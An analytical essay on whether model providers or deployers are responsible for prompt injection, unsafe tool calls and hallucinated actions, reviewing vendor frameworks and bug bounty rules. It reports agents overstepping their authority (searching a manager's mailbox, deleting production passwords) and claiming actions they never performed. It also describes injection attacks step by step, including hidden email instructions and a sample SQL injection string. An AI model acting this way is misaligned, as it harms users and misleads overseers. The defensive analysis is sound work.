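# Who is responsible for flaws in AI models: the provider or the deployer?

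## Providers, deployers and the three flaws in dispute

A large language model is a program that continues text by predicting what comes next. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models. Far more organisations build products on top of them, such as customer-service assistants, coding tools and programs that sort email. Those products inherit the model's weaknesses. A model can follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page, use the tools connected to it in harmful ways, and act on things it has made up. When that hurts somebody, the company that trained the model and the company that built the product can each blame the other.

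Companies that sell models often treat these weaknesses as application problems for the customer to handle. Critics reply that the weaknesses come with the model and are the responsibility of whoever trained it. Security specialists use language that fits both views. The OWASP GenAI Security Project calls its ranking of risks a top ten for "applications". SC Media reports that the 2026 edition again puts prompt injection first, with "excessive agency" (roughly, too much power to act) third. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also introduces prompt injection as an application vulnerability, but a paragraph later traces it to current models, which "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". Because both descriptions are accurate, the argument is hard to settle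 by defining the flaws.

### From the model to the user

The provider is the company that trains a model and supplies it to others. The deployer is the organisation that builds or runs an application on that model. The EU's AI Act defines both words differently. A cloud platform often hosts the provider's model and sells deployers access to it. The application's user may be the deployer's customer or employee.

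This chain carries mostly text. The deployer writes a system prompt, which gives standing instructions for its application. Its software joins this prompt to the user's input and sends both to the model through a paid interface. The programmer Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, found it "somewhat surprising" that developers built software by joining strings together like this. They still do, though many applications are now agents. An agent, as the US standards body NIST (2025) describes it, prompts a model repeatedly, runs the functions that the model's output calls for, and feeds the results into the next prompt. The deployer usually sees none of the model's training. Access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) might not help much. NIST warns that organisations may be unable to audit weights for vulnerabilities in the way they can often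 audit open-source code.

One company can hold several of these roles. Google trains the Gemini models, runs Google Cloud, and offers a personal agent called Gemini Spark, which connects to Gmail and Calendar. Willison noted at its announcement that Spark runs on a Gemini model inside Google's cloud. Microsoft builds Copilot into Word and its other office programs and owns the cloud it runs on, but has relied heavily on OpenAI for the model. The roles were fully separate when Cline, which makes a coding tool, used Anthropic's Claude to sort bug reports filed in its public code repository. Anthropic supplied the model and the connecting software, and Cline chose to let the model run shell commands whenever anyone filed a report. If Gemini Spark leaks a user's mail, Google can't blame another company for the model, but either Anthropic or Cline could be responsible for a failure in Cline's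 system.

### One stream of tokens

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for the next token, $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$, from all the tokens before it. That sequence contains the system prompt, the user's question and the text of a web page that the agent has just opened, with no separate channel for instructions. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'", whereas a database can keep commands and data apart.

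Providers try to restore the distinction with role tags, which label a passage as coming from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool. A model is supposed to follow the system prompt over the user, and to use the content of a web page without obeying it. But a tag is only more input, and its authority depends on what the model learned in training. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, give reason to doubt that models learn it well. They trained classifiers on models' internal activity, using passages that differed only in their tags, so that the classifiers could learn only from the tags. When they then tagged text written in the style of a model's private reasoning as a user's message, the classifiers still identified it as the model's reasoning. In these tests, the style of the text, which an attacker can choose, had more influence than the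 provider's tags.

Training, detectors and better labelling can all help a model resist more of these attempts. David C objects that such measures impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. OpenAI has conceded much the same, writing in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Three flaws and a neighbour

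Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. Willison proposed the name on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside published examples against OpenAI's GPT-3. In the first example, the prompt was to translate a sentence into French, but GPT-3 followed an instruction in that sentence to ignore the translation request and output "Haha pwned!!"

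That was direct injection, because the person typing was the attacker. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in material that the model will read while working for someone else. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it for interview. NIST notes that the user is often the victim of indirect injection. Usage of the term varies, which matters in arguments over scope. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which excludes direct injection.

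A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to break its safety rules, for instance to produce instructions for making a drug. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats jailbreaking as a possible subclass or goal of prompt injection, since injection also covers stealing data and misusing tools. The survey adds that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database, a point that critics of deployers like.

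A tool call is a request by the model to run a function, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It is unsafe if it does harm or goes beyond what the user authorised, even if no attacker is involved. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's authority as a boundary $B = (D, T, S, H)$: the data it may see, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and how long it may continue. The agent drifts when it takes at least one action outside $B$ without being prompted to. In the paper's opening example, a user asks for a follow-up email, and the agent searches private customer history and a manager's mailbox to enrich the draft. The paper distinguishes drift from over-privilege, where someone gave the agent too much access at the start. On about 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run finished the job within bounds, which shows that the overreach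 was avoidable on those tasks.

Coding agents can overstep their instructions destructively. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to tidy a folder that held some rubbish and the only copy of a set of production passwords, and three deleted the passwords. They also found that the same model overstepped far more often in some products than in others, so the software around the model also affects how often it oversteps. What counts as overstepping is open to argument. *OverAct* (2026), a study of agents that handle private data, uses the request "check my balance" to distinguish what a user's literal words require from what that user would actually want.

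A model's inventions are usually called hallucinations. A hallucinated action is either an action based on something invented or a report of an action that never happened. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the first kind from ordinary mistakes. In one of its cases, an agent has to message two colleagues about their passwords. The agent clicks the wrong thing and fails to open the second colleague's chat, which is a mistake. It then hallucinates by acting as though the chat had opened, even though the screen still shows the first colleague, and sends him the second colleague's password. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on office software, covers the second kind, with one label for claiming an action that does not appear in the log and another for claiming success against the evidence. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) also covers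 agents that report steps they never performed.

The three categories overlap because prompt injection and hallucination can cause unsafe tool calls. The misdirected password, for example, involved both a hallucination and an unsafe tool call.

### A support assistant, step by step

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a retailer runs a support assistant on a provider's model. The retailer's software passes each incoming email to the model and gives it one tool to fetch a customer's record and another to send email. An attacker emails a complaint about a late parcel. Below the complaint, the attacker adds white text on a white background, stating that the assistant is authorised to complete an identity check and must include another named customer's home address in its reply. Real attacks are similar. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email stating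 that the assistant had "full authorization" to send an employee's details to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked in half of the tests.

The email first enters the model's input, and the retailer controls how. The retailer can strip invisible text, run a detector over the message, and wrap it in markers that label it as outside content. The provider determines, through training, how the model treats those markers. OpenAI cautions that detectors usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting one becomes as hard as spotting a lie.

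The model then produces its output, and the provider has the most influence over this step. The model gives an answer about the parcel if its training works, and requests the other customer's record if the training fails. The retailer can reword its system prompt or buy a different model, but it cannot retrain the one it rents.

At this point the model has only emitted text naming a function and a customer, and the retailer's code decides whether to run the function. The software company Red Hat tells deployers that the model may propose actions, but only the surrounding software should authorise them. David C passes on a rule for doing so, that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. A stranger who emails a shop has no right to see another customer's record, so an assistant handling the stranger's email should not be able to open it. That limit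 makes the lookup fail, which stops the attack even though the injection worked. The provider could not have set the limit, because it does not know which record belongs to which customer.

Without the limit, the record comes back as more tokens and the model drafts a reply containing the address. The retailer can still scan outgoing mail for personal data or have an employee approve each message, though this reduces the labour the assistant saves. Restricting mail to the customer who wrote in is a sensible control elsewhere, but it doesn't help here because that customer is the attacker. The provider can train the model to ask before it discloses private information. In ChatGPT, OpenAI goes further and either shows the user what information is about to be sent or blocks it, but there OpenAI is also the deployer. It advises others who connect a model to their own systems to ask what controls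 a human agent in the same position should have, and to build those.

Two incidents that Willison recorded in 2026 resemble the invented one. In the first, a hidden instruction in one email led the assistant of Superhuman, an email company, to send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's online form. The data could get out because a rule in the application let it load images from a Google address, which is the kind of mistake a deployer makes. In the second, attackers simply asked Meta's support bot to link Instagram accounts to new email addresses, and it did. Willison doubted that this counted as prompt injection. Meta had given the bot the power to hand over accounts, so the attack required only a model that follows polite requests.

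The retailer can leak the record even without an attacker. The model might confuse two customers with similar names, or open a stranger's file because it seemed helpful. The limit on lookups would prevent both errors, but it would not stop the assistant from telling a customer that a refund has gone through when it never made the refund call. To address that, the retailer has to check the model's claims against its own logs, or the provider has to train a model that makes fewer false claims.

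### Four meanings of "responsible"

Asking who is responsible for the leaked address may mean asking who caused the flaw. The attacker wrote the email, but the provider's training left the model prone to follow it, and the retailer gave the model open access to records. Whoever causes a flaw may also be unable to remove it, and according to OpenAI, no provider can remove this one entirely.

Or they may be asking who can reduce the harm. In the example, both companies can do something about it at almost every step. Better training makes a bad request less likely for every deployer. A limit on lookups protects only one retailer, but it holds no matter how cleverly the attacker writes.

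Somebody must also warn deployers when a researcher finds an attack prompt that works on their model, because every deployer of that model is exposed and most have no way of knowing. In ordinary software security, a bug bounty programme pays outside researchers to report security flaws within a stated scope, and a CVE is a public identifier for a known software vulnerability. For example, CVE-2025-32711 identifies EchoLeak, in which a single email made Microsoft Copilot leak files, according to lecture slides from UT Austin.

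The last question is who must compensate the customer whose address was leaked. That depends on contracts, courts and statutes, and the outcome can differ from the answers to the other three questions. A contract can make the retailer pay the full compensation even though the provider's model obeyed the email. A legislature can assign liability to whichever company could have prevented the leak most cheaply, regardless of who caused the flaw.

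## What vendors' security frameworks and product documentation say

Companies that sell models publish product guides for their own customers and security frameworks for the whole industry. Both mainly cover who should put which safeguard in place. They rarely discuss who caused a flaw, and they leave compensation to contracts. The documents conflict even on safeguards. Amazon makes the customer responsible for preventing prompt injection, while a coalition to which Amazon belongs makes the model's provider accountable for how vulnerable the model is to it.

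### Amazon's comparison with SQL injection

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out models from several companies through a service called Bedrock. The Bedrock documentation page *Prompt injection security* applies the shared responsibility model, a cloud computing scheme that divides security duties between supplier and customer. AWS is responsible for securing the hardware, the networks and Bedrock itself. Customers are responsible for preventing prompt injection because AWS considers it "an application-level security concern, similar to SQL injection in database applications". AWS notes that it supplies secure database engines, but that customers still have to write code that prevents SQL injection.

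SQL is the language that programs use to query databases. Suppose the retailer from the earlier example finds a customer's record by pasting whatever somebody types into a command:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '[typed text]'`

If somebody types Hall, the database returns Hall's record. But if they type `' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark ends the name early and the rest adds a condition that is true of every row, so the database returns every customer's record.

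A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer sends the database a command with a placeholder for the input, `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?`, and the database works out the command's structure before it receives the typed text. It can then only compare that text with the names on file. If someone types `' OR '1'='1`, the database looks for a customer with that name and finds none. The programmer doesn't have to foresee particular attacks, because no input can change the command's structure.

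A language model has no equivalent stage, because the retailer's prompt and the customer's email reach it as a single sequence of tokens. AWS nevertheless recommends parameterised queries and avoiding string concatenation in its advice on prompt injection. These measures protect any database behind the application but not the model, because an application has to join strings to write a prompt. AWS also recommends removing or escaping special characters, which helps in SQL, where a quotation mark has a special function. It would not have helped here, because the hidden text in the email was ordinary English.

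Other items on AWS's list fit the problem better. AWS recommends giving the application as few privileges as possible, testing it with simulated attacks, and turning on Bedrock's filter, called a guardrail. Customers who build agents can also have a model judge whether each input is safe before the agent processes it, though an attacker may be able to fool that model too. AWS adds that newer models differentiate between system and user prompts, and refers customers to the model provider's documentation for advice on particular models. So AWS accepts that the choice of model matters. But it divides duties only between itself and the customer, even though a third company often trained the model that the customer uses on Bedrock.

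David C of the National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous, because it leads security staff to expect a complete fix. David C instead compares a model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with lower privileges tricks into misusing its higher ones. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a model is "inherently confusable", so the people who build a system around it can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. If they can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests, their application may be a poor use for a language model.

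This removes the reason AWS gives for its division of duties. Customers can fairly be held responsible for SQL injection because a complete remedy exists and they only have to use it. No such remedy is available for models, so a deployer can follow every item on AWS's list and still suffer an injection. It would be more defensible for AWS to ask customers to limit the damage from prompt injection than to ask them, as it does, to prevent it.

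Much of the division of responsibility still holds without the comparison, though. David C's recommendations are mostly for people who build systems, who are advised to use ordinary code to limit tools and to log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. David C also recalls that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had spread through websites that mostly lacked protection, and declined as a decade of breaches led to "better defaults and better approaches". Customers don't usually set the defaults of the software they buy, so even with SQL injection, some of the work fell to suppliers.

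### Google's list of who can mitigate each risk

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is a set of security guidance. Its central catalogue, *Risks*, divides the work between "model creators", who train models, and "model consumers", who build products on them, which roughly correspond to the provider and the deployer. Google assigns each risk to whoever is responsible for enacting the controls that can mitigate it, regardless of its cause. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* separately shows where in development each risk arises.

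Google lists both creators and consumers as responsible for prompt injection. The controls are filters on the model's input and output, and adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks so that it learns to resist them. This gives the provider a task that AWS leaves out. Google assigns several other risks to consumers alone, including Insecure Model Output and Rogue Actions. Insecure Model Output is output that nobody checks before it reaches a user or another program. Rogue Actions are unintended actions by an agent, "whether accidental or malicious", and include most unsafe tool calls.

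Google names only consumers as able to mitigate Rogue Actions, both in its framework and in a later extension, *Focus on Agents*. This is hard to reconcile with its own explanation of the risk. Google traces accidental rogue actions to "mistakes in task planning, reasoning, or environment sensing", which the variability of model responses can make worse. *Focus on Agents* adds that this risk is "sometimes known as misalignment" and gives the example of an agent that emails the wrong Mike. It also explains that an agent plans with a "reasoning core", which typically consists of one or more models. Whoever trains those models has a large influence on how well they plan.

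If Google sorts risks by who can remedy them, its entry for Rogue Actions should include creators as well as consumers. A consumer can restrict an agent's permissions or make it ask before it sends anything, and both measures work whatever the cause of the mistake. But Google's *Controls* also maps output validation to Rogue Actions and lists both creators and consumers as able to implement it. Creators belong under Insecure Model Output for the same reason, because *Controls* maps adversarial training to that risk and creators can do that too.

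Poor upkeep may explain this as well as policy does. *Risks* lists output validation as the only control for Insecure Model Output, but *Controls* doesn't map it to that risk. Google also leaves creators some responsibility, since it expects both creators and deployers to apply red teaming (staged attacks on one's own system) and incident response to every risk. The larger gap is that the listed controls include adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand hostile input, but no training to reduce ordinary errors, such as confusing two people named Mike. Google included ordinary errors in its framework, which a security framework might well omit, and assigned them only to the deployer.

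### The Coalition for Secure AI's five layers

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project that began in July 2024, has more than 45 partner organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which the governing board approved on 26 May, is the most detailed attempt by vendors to divide these duties.

CoSAI divides an AI system into five layers:

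- **AI Business and Usage:** the organisation's rules, staff training and compliance with regulations.
- **AI Information:** the data, and who or what may see it.
- **AI Application:** the product built on the model, with its tools and agents.
- **AI Platform:** the service that hosts and runs the model.
- **AI Model Provider:** the training, testing and documentation of the model.

Within the layers, CoSAI wants "exactly one accountable party per activity". Its charts distinguish the accountable party, which answers for the result, from parties that do the work or support it. For example, the provider is accountable for the model's safety and security systems, and the application's developer is accountable for the application's safety systems.

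CoSAI illustrates the rule with a case much like the retailer's, in which a prompt injection gets past a chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal information from a database. It divides responsibility for the breach among four parties. The model provider is responsible for the base model's susceptibility to such attacks, and must disclose known weaknesses in the model card, a published summary of the model's properties and limits. The cloud platform is responsible for the isolation that stops the damage from spreading. The application developer is responsible for filters and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach, and responding to the incident. A retailer that built its own assistant would have the responsibilities of both the developer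 and the deploying organisation.

In its announcement of the framework, CoSAI (2026) says more bluntly that the provider "owns" the susceptibility. That is hard to reconcile with AWS's view that prompt injection is a problem in the customer's application. The framework's reviewers included an Amazon employee and employees of Google and Anthropic. Their reviews don't amount to endorsement by their companies, since CoSAI adds that its members don't necessarily share the views in the paper.

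The rule of one accountable party doesn't fully settle who is responsible for the breach. CoSAI can apply it only by dividing the breach into four activities, although the customer whose address leaked suffered a single harm. CoSAI proposes asking which layer's controls failed, but a successful injection always means that the model failed to resist it, so the provider's layer fails every time. If the retailer's access controls failed too, the framework gives no way to weigh the two failures against each other. CoSAI's list of evidence also breaks the rule by naming two accountable parties for three of the five layers.

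CoSAI assigns accountability for agents by their level of autonomy, from L0 (the system only provides information) to L5 (it makes decisions across several domains and people review them afterwards). At L0 and L1, the user or organisation is accountable for what the agent does. At L2 and L3, where a person approves plans or watches the agent work, the application developer is accountable. At L4 and L5, the developer shares accountability with the "agentic provider", the company that supplies the software for running agents, while the organisation remains accountable for setting the agent's limits. CoSAI doesn't name the model provider at any of these levels. It holds the provider responsible when a model follows an attacker's instructions, but doesn't assign it a share of responsibility when an agent exceeds its limits unprompted, which is close to Google's position on Rogue Actions. A company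 that trains models and also sells agent software, as OpenAI does, would share accountability as an agentic provider.

A note at the end of CoSAI's framework excludes hallucinations from its scope. CoSAI still cites one as a warning, in which Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's policy on bereavement fares.

An appendix on prompts assigns responsibility for each kind of text that enters a model. If the retailer rents its model through a managed platform, the retailer is responsible for the system prompt and user input, and shares responsibility for retrieved documents. The agentic provider is responsible for the prompts that govern planning and tool calls. The model provider is responsible only for built-in safety prompts, whether the customer runs everything itself or buys a finished product. The attacker's email arrives as user input, so the retailer is responsible for it. The appendix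 is consistent with the four-way split because it covers only the state of the inputs, while the split also covers how the model reacts to them. A provider that wanted to minimise its role could still quote only the appendix.

### Whether documentation is enough

CoSAI makes the provider accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting its weaknesses. Its description of the provider's role also includes secure training and testing the model's security. Under this wording, publishing a frank model card fulfills only part of the provider's duty.

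The evidence that CoSAI asks for is easier to supply. At a minimum, a provider hands over model cards, documents on its training data, bias evaluations, red-team results and an inventory of software components. Red teaming does test the model, but the framework sets no score that the model has to reach. A provider that found hidden instructions fooled its model half the time could still meet the minimum by publishing that figure with the other documents. The detailed requirements are in a companion workbook. The framework defines no consequences for falling short and leaves enforcement, liability and remedies to law, contracts and company policy.

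CoSAI is stricter with the most autonomous agents. It asks for tests of the kill switch every month or after each deployment, reviews of the agent's permissions, and complete logs of its actions. For L5 agents, it also asks for staged attacks at least every quarter. This work falls mostly to the companies that build and run agents. The framework has no comparable schedule for retesting a model against new injection attacks.

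Good documentation would still be useful. A retailer that knew how often a model follows hidden instructions could compare models before buying one and decide whether to let its assistant send mail without approval. But publishing that rate in a model card doesn't make the model less likely to follow them, so deployers would still carry all of the risk unless providers also improved their training. CoSAI also wants providers to publish vulnerability disclosures. Whether these cover prompt injection depends on whether providers consider a successful injection a vulnerability, which their bug bounty rules indicate.

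### Microsoft's and OpenAI's advice to developers

On its page about shared responsibility for AI, Microsoft describes three layers (platform, application and usage) and generally assigns security duties to whoever performs the task. The customer's share therefore depends on what it buys. In an e-book, Microsoft says that a customer using a finished product such as Copilot is responsible for its data and how its staff use the service. A customer that builds an application on Microsoft's hosted AI services must also secure the application, and one that brings its own model must secure the model too.

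Microsoft accepts more of the work than AWS does. At the platform layer, it calls for a safety system that filters out harmful inputs, including jailbreaks, and it builds such systems into its hosted services. At the application layer, the builder needs another system to inspect the text sent to the model and the traffic with plugins and data sources. But in its written explanation, Microsoft mentions a model's weights only as something to protect and doesn't discuss training a model to resist attacks. It specifies who should filter injections before they reach the model, but not who should make the model better at ignoring those that get through.

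Microsoft places more of the responsibility for agents on the customer. According to Liberty's *Ensuring Agent Safety in AI Development*, the documentation for Microsoft's toolkit for building agents makes application developers ultimately responsible for secure data flows. In security advice for its Azure cloud service, Microsoft tells customers to attack their own systems regularly and to have a person approve risky steps such as sending data outside the organisation.

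OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for users of the Agent Builder tool that is now filed under "Legacy APIs", gives more practical detail. OpenAI advises developers to keep outside text out of developer messages, because the model gives those precedence over user messages. It also tells them to have the end user approve every operation by a connected tool, including reads, and recommends structured outputs, which restrict what one step of an agent can pass to the next. The retailer could have one model read each email and return only an order number and one of five types of complaint. The next step would receive only those two fields, so the attacker's demand for another customer's address would not reach it. The attacker could still supply a false order number, and OpenAI warns that such isolation reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

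OpenAI also covers mistakes that involve no attacker. An agent may offer a refund it shouldn't, or delete information, because of a hallucination, a misunderstanding or an ambiguous request. OpenAI says "the best way to mitigate this risk" is to strengthen the prompt with clear policies and examples. That makes the developer responsible for preventing hallucinated actions, but the remedy is rather weak, since a better prompt only makes a mistake less likely. OpenAI described a firmer remedy in March 2026, when it compared an AI agent to a human support worker whose software caps the refunds they can give.

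One item in the guide concerns the model itself. OpenAI tells developers to use GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini, which are now old models, because they resist jailbreaks and indirect injection better. That advice makes sense only if training changes the risk. OpenAI also relies on training in its own products. It reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training causes the agent to refuse, and it puts safety training first in its public list of defences against prompt injection. Its guide for developers reasonably concentrates on other measures, since developers can't retrain OpenAI's models. They therefore depend on OpenAI for the defence that it credits with stopping most attacks on ChatGPT.

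### The vendors' best case

The best argument for leaving most of the work to deployers is that only they know what the application is for. OpenAI can't tell which of the retailer's staff may see home addresses, and AWS can't tell whether a £200 refund is routine or alarming. According to Microsoft (2026), a deployer can use such knowledge to give each agent its own identity, a named owner and a stated purpose, limit the agent to the data its task requires, and grant extra privileges only for the duration of a particular job. For example, the retailer's assistant might be able to open a customer's order only while it handles that customer's complaint. A provider with thousands of customers can't write those rules for each of them.

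These limits also work when the model fails, as the limit on lookups did in the retailer's case. David C gives much the same advice as the vendors. He works for a government agency and doesn't sell models, so his agreement is a good reason to take the advice seriously.

The argument shows that deployers have a duty to limit what their agents can do, but not that providers have no duties, and it works less well for some products. An email assistant that answers messages on its owner's behalf can't do its job unless it can read private mail, read mail from strangers and send replies. Some risk will remain after the deployer has set every sensible limit, and how much remains depends on how well the model resists hidden instructions. Permissions also don't stop a retailer's assistant from reporting a refund it never made, and the retailer didn't create that tendency.

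### Commercial motive

Vendors may assign these flaws to customers because doing so saves them money. A company that accepted responsibility for every successful injection would face support costs, compensation claims and pressure to delay new models. CoSAI lists faster sales and lower support costs among the benefits of its framework for vendors. AWS and Microsoft also direct customers to their own products for these problems, Bedrock Guardrails and Azure AI Content Safety respectively.

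None of this proves the motive, and some of the evidence points the other way. Google is itself a model creator, yet it names model creators under prompt injection. The CoSAI framework, to which employees of Meta, Cisco and Intel contributed, assigns the model's susceptibility to the provider. Microsoft advises customers to start with finished products such as Copilot because that minimises the customer's responsibility, so in that case Microsoft's commercial interest lies in taking on more of the work. Much of the wording could also have a more ordinary explanation. A guide for customers concentrates on what customers can do, and AWS could fit a new problem into the division of duties it already had for cloud computing.

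Vendors' guides and frameworks alone can't settle the hypothesis. It would gain support if vendors also refused responsibility for the flaws where accepting it would cost them money, as in bug bounty payments and contract terms. In the guides and frameworks, vendors assign responsibility to providers most often for prompt injection, and hardly ever for harmful or invented actions that involve no attacker.

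| Flaw | Document | Party named |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | AWS, Bedrock documentation | The customer |
| Prompt injection | Google, SAIF risk list | Model creators and model consumers |
| Prompt injection | CoSAI, responsibility framework | The model provider for susceptibility; the platform, developer and deploying organisation for their own safeguards |
| Prompt injection | OpenAI, guide to building agents | The developer, who should also choose a more robust model |
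| Jailbreak | Microsoft, shared responsibility page | Whoever runs the AI platform, which is Microsoft for its hosted services |
| Unsafe tool call | Google, SAIF risk list | Model consumers only |
| Unsafe tool call | CoSAI, responsibility framework | The user or organisation, the developer, or the developer with the agentic provider, depending on autonomy |
| Unsafe tool call | OpenAI, guide to building agents | The developer, with end users approving each operation |
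| Hallucinated action | Google, SAIF extension for agents | Model consumers only, where the mistake leads to a rogue action |
| Hallucinated action | OpenAI, guide to building agents | The developer, through better prompts |
| Hallucinated action | CoSAI, responsibility framework | Nobody, since hallucinations are out of scope |

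## What vendors' bug bounty rules accept and refuse

A company may have to spend money and engineers' time on every flaw it accepts into its bug bounty, so its bounty rules are a better guide to what it regards as its own problem than its advice to customers. They are still imperfect, since a company can refuse to pay for reports of a flaw and work on it anyway.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) surveyed the rules of 264 AI vendors. The three University of Edinburgh researchers wrote it for the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

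### How the Edinburgh researchers collected the rules

Piao and colleagues drew their vendors from product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm, in nine AI categories that include model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms. The sample therefore includes both providers such as OpenAI and deployers such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The researchers left out companies that only put a chatbot on their website, such as a retailer with a support assistant.

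The researchers searched bug bounty platforms, search engines and security.txt files (a standard way for websites to publish a security contact) for each vendor's rules. For 96 vendors (36%), they found no way to report a flaw. The other 168 had a document, ranging from a full bounty programme to little more than an email address. The researchers sorted the contents of these documents under 15 headings, such as scope, rewards and legal protection.

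Only 48 vendors, or 18% of the sample, mentioned AI flaws. Model providers did better than the rest, with 48% mentioning them and only 8% lacking a reporting channel. Piao and colleagues split what the 48 vendors wrote about AI into 422 passages and coded each by theme. To check the coding, two of them independently coded the same 100 passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

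The researchers also used archived web pages to trace 205 changes to AI rules, most of them made from 2023 onwards. Some of the early dates look doubtful. For example, the researchers date a "special note on prompt injection" by Asana, which makes project management software, to 2020, two years before Willison proposed the term.

### Why vendors prefer flaws described by their effects

The 48 vendors' rules contained 140 decisions about particular AI flaws. These are the counts for seven of the types.

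| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, so a difference of one or two decisions means little. They are still safer to rely on than the percentages, because the paper gives the acceptance rate for hallucination as 17% in one place and 14% in another.

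Vendors usually accepted flaws that they described by the security goal violated, such as keeping one customer's data from another, accepting them 29 times and refusing them 3 times. They accepted named attacks on models less often, with 40 acceptances and 18 refusals. They refused flaws in what a model generates, including hallucinations, as often as they accepted them, 25 times each.

Companies can more easily apply their existing rules to a report of a specific effect. Staff can check whether one account has read another's files and rate how serious that is on a scale they already have, whether the cause was a malformed database query or a sentence hidden in an email. A report that a model "can be manipulated" gives them much less to check.

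Microsoft applies this reasoning in its severity classification for AI systems. Its example of prompt injection is a model that wrongly prioritizes text from an untrusted source over the system prompt. That is a failure of the model, but the rating depends on what the attacker gains. Microsoft rates the flaw Critical if the attacker can take another user's data or act on that user's behalf without the victim doing anything, and Important if the victim has to click something. Microsoft does not rate the severity of content problems, such as hate speech or false information, and only decides whether they are in scope.

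On this scale, the email that extracted a customer's address from the retailer's assistant would be Critical. With the limit on lookups in place, the model would be just as easy to fool, but fooling it would have no serious effect to rate.

A model on its own has no customer records or accounts, so data leaks and unauthorised actions happen in applications. A provider that accepts only reports of those effects has promised to repair its own products, but not the model it rents to everybody else. It can also close a report by blocking the route the data took, as Superhuman could by changing its rule on images, without making the model any harder to manipulate.

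Self-interest explains part of the pattern. Vendors nearly always accept model extraction, which threatens their own intellectual property, and nearly always refuse hallucinations, which mostly harm other people. But they accept unauthorised access to data just as readily, even though the victims are often customers. Piao and colleagues found that, of the 13 bounties with separate prices for AI flaws, nine paid more for them than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity and four paid less.

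### Vendors' reasons for refusing

Eight vendors excluded AI flaws on the grounds that the flaws had no demonstrable impact. That is a good reason to reject a jailbreak that only makes a chatbot swear, since jailbreaks typically affect only the session of the user who typed them, as Google's Brown and Jaycox (2024) point out in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. The reason is weaker for hallucinations. Amazon finds that they have no clear effect on an application's security, which may be true, but a customer still loses money if a chatbot promises a refund that never arrives. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents that Piao and colleagues took from a public database, while only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. The database relies heavily on news coverage and so probably overstates these harms, but they are real, and they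 fall outside what security teams are paid to prevent.

Seven vendors called the behaviour expected. Skyscanner, a travel search company, described some of it as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Predictability is a poor excuse for leaving a flaw alone. A model's makers could predict that it would obey a sentence in a web page, and if anything this strengthens the case for warning customers.

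The phrase in the Edinburgh paper's title comes from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. Piao and colleagues quote it as an example of how vendors justify excluding unsafe content, but Google uses it to explain why abuse needs different treatment from security flaws. Google distinguishes security flaws, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features" and need protections against exploitation at scale. It accepts reports of abuse risks under that programme, and so took on the task of providing those protections.

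Five vendors objected that AI flaws are hard to reproduce. Brown and Jaycox explain that when a reported prompt doesn't work, Google's staff can't tell whether the report is wrong, they have made a mistake, or the behaviour occurs only about once in a hundred tries. Further tuning of the model can make a problem disappear and later return.

An attack doesn't have to work every time to succeed, though. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.01$ and 300 emails, that is about 95%. A provider can estimate $p$ by running the same prompt hundreds of times, which costs less than most security testing. Poor reproducibility could justify a smaller reward or a request for better evidence, but it doesn't make the flaw harmless.

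Only two vendors argued that a patch was impossible, but their argument is the most relevant to who should be responsible for the flaw. OpenAI wrote that model security issues are not standalone vulnerabilities that "can be fixed directly". Brown and Jaycox add that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks and that it is hard to tell whether two of them are duplicates. Duplicates matter because Google rewards only the first person to report a flaw.

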